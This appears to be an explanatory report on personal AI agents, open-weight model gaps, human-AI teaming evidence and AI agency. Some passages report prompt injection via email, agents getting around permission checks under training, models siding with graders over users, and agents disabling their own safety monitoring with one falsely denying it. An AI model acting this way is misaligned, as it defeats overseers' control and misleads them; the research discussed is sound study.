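Personal agents can give their users more control. OpenClaw, for example, is a free, open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. It can read messages, manage a calendar and run other programs. It keeps its notes as files on the user's machine, and the user chooses which model it works with. Many choose a company's model because it is more capable, so the arrangement is partly personal and partly central:

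| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who could cut the user off | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's assistant with a memory | The company's data centre | The company, or a government that orders it to | The company |
| A personal agent using a company's model | The company's data centre | The company, though the user could switch models | The user, but the company receives whatever the agent sends |
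| An open-weight model on rented chips | A rented data centre | The owner of the chips, though the user could move the model | The user, on someone else's machine |
| An open-weight model at home | The user's computer | Nobody from a distance | The user |

Running an agent at home gives the user the most independence but also the most work. The user has to keep the agent secure, and a hidden instruction in an email might trick it into sending private files to a stranger.

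### How far behind a home computer is

Independence has practical value because the models people can run themselves are surprisingly good. Epoch AI has measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through a company's servers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) includes the UK AI Security Institute's own estimate of the gap in cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests, some of which have private questions.

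| What the tests measured | Source | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Many abilities combined, open-weight models | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public tests, open-weight models | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private tests, open-weight models | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
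| Cyber skills, open-weight models | Semafor, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills, open-weight models | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Several general tests, models that fit on one gaming card | Epoch AI, August 2025 | 6–12 months |

The larger gap on private tests suggests that some open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about small models, so the real delay for home users may be longer than its estimate. That estimate is also more than a year old.

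A lag of a few months can make a large difference. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If it rose steadily, a model seven months behind would have scored about 44% when the leader reached 80%.

Many open-weight models are also far too big to run at home. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill 1,400 GB, or the memory of 44 gaming cards with 32 GB each. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 therefore have to rent someone else's computers, although they can choose whose.

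Home users benefit from falling costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics had been falling five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Ahmad Osman, who encourages people to run AI at home, predicted that by late 2027 a single gaming card would run a model that matches GLM-5.2, one of the largest open-weight models. He expects that model to be smaller and more efficient, since GLM-5.2 itself would not fit on the card.

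Whether the delay matters depends on the job. A model that can tidy up a letter can still do it just as well after a better model comes out. One programmer, commenting on *How far behind are open models*, had access to a leading Claude model but sometimes preferred an open-weight one with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The programmer preferred it because it did the boring work well but made enough mistakes that they had to keep understanding the code. But in a lawsuit or a cyberattack, the other side may have the best model available, and someone relying on last year's could lose.

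### The people who still want to own their AI

Smart still expects AI to become much more personal. In an essay in *The Ultimate Team-Up*, by Smart, Vivancos and colleagues, he divides AI into "top-down" systems, which companies and governments run, and personal ones, which learn about their users and are controlled by them. He thinks the best personal AIs today are open-source models on people's own devices, though he admits they have very little security. He advises readers, "Don't just rent AI; strive to have agency over it." The writer Doc Searls argues in the same collection that people need personal AI to participate fully in digital society.

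Smart hopes that millions of personal AIs will keep powerful organisations in check. If 3.5% of people told their agents to boycott a corrupt company or send a regulator sound legal arguments, he thinks the company or regulator would probably have to change course. He takes the figure from research on nonviolent protest, and it may not apply to agents. People who march show how much they care by accepting some risk and inconvenience. An agent can send a thousand letters with no effort from its owner, and a regulator that knows this may give them less weight.

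Smart also forecasts that locally controlled AI will be more capable than central AI by 2031. He credits this projection to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's list of its work on open-weight models doesn't include it. In support, he says the total computing power behind small, local AI is growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the large central systems. If both rates lasted for five years, the ratio of local to central computing power would grow about 1,000-fold (4⁵). Even then, the local total would be spread over a huge number of separate machines, and a million weak models cannot necessarily do what one strong model can.

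His argument for control doesn't depend on that forecast. A personal AI a year behind the best could still be worth having for someone who wants to keep their medical questions private, or whose business would suffer if a foreign government cut off its AI supplier. Smart expects personal agents to run soon in a "secure private cloud" provided by the big AI companies. That would be cheaper and easier than a home computer, but users would still depend on a company's promises, as Character.AI's customers did.

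## Do AI systems augment people or work on their own?

In the 2000s, chess was the favourite example of people who hoped that computers would amplify human intelligence. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet for years afterwards a person with a chess program could often beat the program playing alone. Vernor Vinge had suggested this kind of team in 1993, and Kasparov promoted it.

### Two amateurs and three computers

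In June 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could take any help from computers or other people. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with ratings of 1685 and 1398. They ran four chess programs on three computers. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong colleague, by 2½ points to 1½.

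The gap *d* between two players' ratings predicts what share of the points the weaker one will score:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Some of the amateurs' opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher, so without computers the amateurs could have expected to score about one point in every 300 games against them. Many people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the amateurs, but he denied it.

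Kasparov discussed the tournament five years later in an essay that Hear Ye!'s *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) quotes. According to the extract in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he thought the amateurs had won because their skill at making their computers look deeply into the right positions made up for their opponents' better understanding of chess and faster machines. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a powerful computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. *The Rise and Fall*, a history of these teams, calls this one of the most cited ideas about working with AI.

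A four-game final is weak evidence for a general law. The lesson also depended on chess programs making mistakes that a person could find. The best programs are now rated above 3,500, while no person has ever reached 2,900. The two rating scales are not exactly comparable, but with a 600-point gap, the best human player in history would be expected to score about 3% against these programs. Someone who overrules such a program will usually choose a worse move. People can still choose openings and decide which positions deserve more computing time, but they add very little to the choice of moves.

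Even measuring what people added is difficult, because researchers have to use a chess program to judge the moves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which compares the teams with programs playing alone, notes that the chess program Stockfish tends to give evaluations 50–60% higher than the program Rybka does for the same position.

### When a second opinion makes things worse

Experiments on other tasks have also found that a person and an AI do not automatically make a good team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the team with whichever partner did better alone, using a measure called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction, it is

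*g* = (team's average score − better partner's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Across 370 comparisons, human-AI teams did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen team score would beat a randomly chosen score from the better of the two about 44% of the time. The teams did beat people working without AI, so the AI was helping, but giving the whole job to whichever was better at it would have worked better still, on average.

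The average hides a large difference between tasks. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but the team managed only 69%, as Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, recounts. A little bad judgement is enough to do this. If people overrule the AI on a random share *x* of the reviews, their accuracy is

0.73(1 − *x*) + 0.27*x*

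because each reversal is right only when the AI was wrong. Overruling about one review in eleven brings this down to 69%. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who know the subject well can tell when to ignore the AI.

Teams also did relatively better at creating something, such as a piece of writing, than at making decisions. MIT Sloan lists creative work of this kind among the more promising uses for teams, though few of the experiments tested it. Nearly all the experiments used AI far weaker than today's, so they are better evidence of how teams go wrong than of how often they do so now.

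A more recent medical study combined answers from doctors and several AI models, instead of asking a doctor to approve or reject an AI's answer. The study, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, covered more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI models, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes.

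Suppose two doctors and an AI are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. At least two of the three will be right in 78% of cases:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If the AI improves to 95% and the doctors do not, the same vote is right only 89% of the time, so the patient would be better off with the AI alone. The group can fix this by giving the AI's answer more weight, but the doctors' answers then matter less and less, which is roughly what happened in chess.

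### Programmers who would not work without AI

Programming is a harder test than spotting fake reviews because a single task can take hours and has many good solutions. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected it to save them time, and afterwards they still believed that it had.

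METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Programmers who returned, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

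METR considers the newer figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks in case METR told them to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

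Keeping some tasks out of the trial can hide nearly all of AI's benefit. A programmer might have nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours alone but 2 with AI. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, METR will find no benefit.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the results and found that AI made work about 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks where programmers had expected it to help a lot. These programmers evidently had some idea of where AI was useful, though the earlier group had misjudged its overall effect.

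The first trial is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them, but it is a poor guide to AI at the end of 2026, when agents can do much longer jobs. Its measure, a person's time on one task, also no longer fits the work well. Some programmers in the second trial started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they could not easily tell METR how long each task took.

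### How people share the work with Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. A conversation counts as automation when the user hands over a task with little or no further input. The user might give a single instruction, such as "translate this document", or make a series of requests for changes, such as asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual. In augmentation, the user collaborates more with Claude, for example by working through an idea with it or asking it to teach them something.

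In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude.ai website. The API lets a company's own software call Claude. Anthropic reported that by November, augmentation was ahead of automation on the website, 52% to 45%. In February 2026, Anthropic found that augmentation had risen slightly on both the API and the website.

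These figures don't show that Claude was becoming less autonomous, because they count conversations, which vary enormously in length. If someone has nine five-minute chats with an AI and sets an agent to work for ten hours, 90% of the sessions are augmentation but 93% of the AI's working time is automation. The June 2026 edition of the index says that chat transcripts no longer give a full picture of how AI is used, because so much use now consists of long tasks for agents.

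That edition, by Anthropic (2026), also rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kinds of task. For example, to produce a blog post, people typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times in the chat and office products, but gave Claude Code a single prompt. The difference was smaller, but still present, when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. Whether AI augments people or works on its own therefore depends on the product and the user's habits as well as on what the model can do.

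Users sometimes do more work when Claude automates more. In conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those about the tasks of the worst-paid, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Together, these differences account for about twice as much text (1.34 × 1.53 ≈ 2.05).

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and they often got the most value from AI when they reorganised jobs around it. The last finding supports Douglas Engelbart's 1962 argument that people should improve tools and working methods together. "Augmentation or automation" can be the wrong question to ask about a whole company, because the effects can differ between workers. An engineer who directs several agents may feel greatly augmented,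 while the company no longer hires the junior engineer who would once have helped.

Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US Labor Department's database, according to Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, in Fortune (2026). He also found no sign that unemployment had risen faster among people whose work Claude was automating. But an occupation can shrink a lot without disappearing, because one person can take over the remaining tasks of several colleagues.

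### Writing the code and checking it

Anthropic has gone much further than most of its customers in delegating work to AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

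The 90% figure measures who typed the code, not who decided what it should do. But that much code is hard to supervise closely. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024, 45 times as much would be 4,500 lines, which would take 15 hours to review carefully at 300 lines an hour. The engineer therefore has to rely on tests, read only the riskiest parts, or ask another AI to do some of the reviewing.

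Utah is reducing human review of an AI in planned steps. In October 2026 the state approved a trial in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and similar products. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), a doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

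These steps give some protection against common mistakes but much less against rare ones. If the true rate of serious errors is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

If the AI's serious error rate, *r*, is 3%, it still has about a 5% chance of making no serious errors with 100 patients. A perfect record at that stage would therefore leave a real possibility that the rate is that high. After 500 patients without an error, the equivalent rate would be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but more dangerous drugs would need much longer trials.

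The Riemann proof began as augmentation and ended close to autonomy. By his own account, Levent Alpöge led at first and Claude led near the end. He did not have to keep up with Claude for mathematicians to trust the result, because a computer could check every line. When a field has a reliable test of success that does not depend on human judgement, as chess and mathematics do, people can use a machine's work without being able to follow it.

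### Week-long tasks and weak judgement

METR's best-known measurement estimates how long a task an AI can do. It asks people and AI systems to attempt the same tasks, and rates each task by how long it takes people. It then fits a curve of roughly this form to the AI's results:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, β sets how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the AI's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

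METR published its latest results in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold a year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for METR knowing only roughly how long tasks take people, since few people attempt each task and some fail. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But the horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

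A one-week horizon also does not mean that an AI can replace an employee for a week. Suppose an AI has an even chance of completing a 40-hour job, and an expert needs 4 hours to check the result. If the expert redoes every failure from scratch, the job takes an average of 4 + 0.5 × 40 = 24 hours of the expert's time. That saves 16 hours, but the company still needs someone who could have done the job alone.

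The technologist Ramez Naam thinks such tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared estimates based on METR's measurements with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as those AI could actually handle at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Some gap is not surprising, because everyday work involves unclear instructions and unwritten standards. Even a 40-fold overestimate would be a little over five doublings, or about 19 months of progress at the recent rate. Naam's finding that the gap has been growing is a more serious problem for forecasters.

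METR's own results point to a similar weakness. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning helps less with such work, because no program can quickly check whether a research question was well chosen. METR's report on the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Researchers have the most trouble scoring the tasks that would best show whether AI can work alone.

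### How a text predictor became an agent

Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help with nearly every goal. His example was a robot built with the goal of winning chess games. A language model has no such goal after pretraining. It can continue a burglar's confession or a police report without preferring either outcome.

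Developers then added agency by connecting the model to tools and by training it with reinforcement learning. To let the model use tools, a program gives it instructions, runs the command the model writes, such as one to open a file, and adds the result to the model's input so that it can write the next command. The user sets the goal, and the loop normally ends when the task is done.

Omohundro expected AI systems to become consistent pursuers of goals by rewriting themselves to remove damaging mistakes. Today's agents became better at pursuing goals because people trained them to finish tasks. Yet this training can produce something like the drives he predicted, even if the systems don't rewrite themselves. Suppose a permission check stops an agent from finishing a job, and the agent gets around it in 2 of 16 practice attempts. If those two attempts score highest, training makes the agent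 more likely to get around such checks, although nobody intended this and the agent need not care about its own survival. Developers can penalise this behaviour, but only when they notice it.

Researchers have begun to study the lasting effects of this training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) reports work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

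It is hard to infer a model's aim from most of its behaviour. A model that writes correct code might be trying to help the user or to earn a high score. The researchers set these aims against each other so that they could tell them apart. The result comes from one run without the safety training that a public model would receive, so it shows a tendency that developers have to counteract, but not how strong that tendency is in finished products.

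*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how such traits spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks. If 100,000 practice attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are spread over 10,000 kinds, it has 10. A general habit of working out what the grader wants can earn a reward in all 100,000 attempts either way. Developers want variety because it makes models more widely useful, so they cannot easily avoid this pressure.

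Omohundro foresaw a version of this problem in his example of a chess robot that changes its own record of wins. His remedy was to give the robot a goal that refers to the real world, which assumes that people can write the goal directly. Developers of language models can describe a goal in words, but training rewards a score, and the model may learn to maximize that score rather than pursue the goal.

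There is also some evidence from real use. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory. Persistence would fit Omohundro's argument quite well, because he never claimed that the robot would need a bad motive. However, two incidents do not show a lasting desire for power. An agent that removes an obstacle to today's task is much less dangerous than one that plans for years to prevent anyone from ever stopping it, and Omohundro's strongest conclusions were about the second kind.

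### Whether people can keep up

Vinge hoped that researchers with amplified intelligence could keep up with events as a singularity approached. In his 2005 talk, he mentioned two ways to amplify people, which were biology and better connections between people and computers. Biology has contributed very little so far, and no drug makes healthy people dramatically more intelligent. Brain implants have mainly helped small numbers of people with paralysis to communicate or control a computer. Most of the amplification since 2005 has come through ordinary screens and keyboards, and the biggest recent gains have come from AI itself.

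This makes Vinge's hope harder to judge, because he saw amplification as a way for people to stay close to the machines. Anthropic's staff are probably the best test, since they have some of the strongest AI and use it constantly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that output per person rose as employees adopted new AI tools. Programmers produced more code, salespeople closed more sales, and the company processed more contracts per person.

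By August 2026, the agents that employees worked with directly were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools that showed them what the agents were doing, and hiring managers began to put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise.

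Checking only a sample of AI agents' work saves time but misses mistakes. Suppose agents produce 1,000 pieces of work, five of which contain a serious mistake, and someone reads a random tenth. The chance of missing all five is about 59% (0.9⁵). A second AI can look through everything and choose what the person should read, which helps if it is good at finding mistakes. The person then has to trust that AI, and it may miss the same mistakes as the first if both had similar training.

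Scientists elsewhere seem to get the most help with only part of their work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up about a third of ordinary Claude sessions and nearly half of those in Claude Code, though researchers spent an estimated 28% of their time on it. Scientists in an accompanying survey thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results than analysis did. Faster analysis by AI makes a good question more valuable, so for now scientists still have plenty to do.

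Vinge's hope has therefore come true in a limited way. Researchers with AI can do far more than they could without it, and they still decide what most projects are for. But they can no longer follow all the work that agents do for them, even at Anthropic, where staff understand AI unusually well. Vinge said only that amplification might allow "some thoughtful consideration and control", and people at Anthropic still have that. How much of it they keep will depend on whether they can check the agents' work without reading it all.
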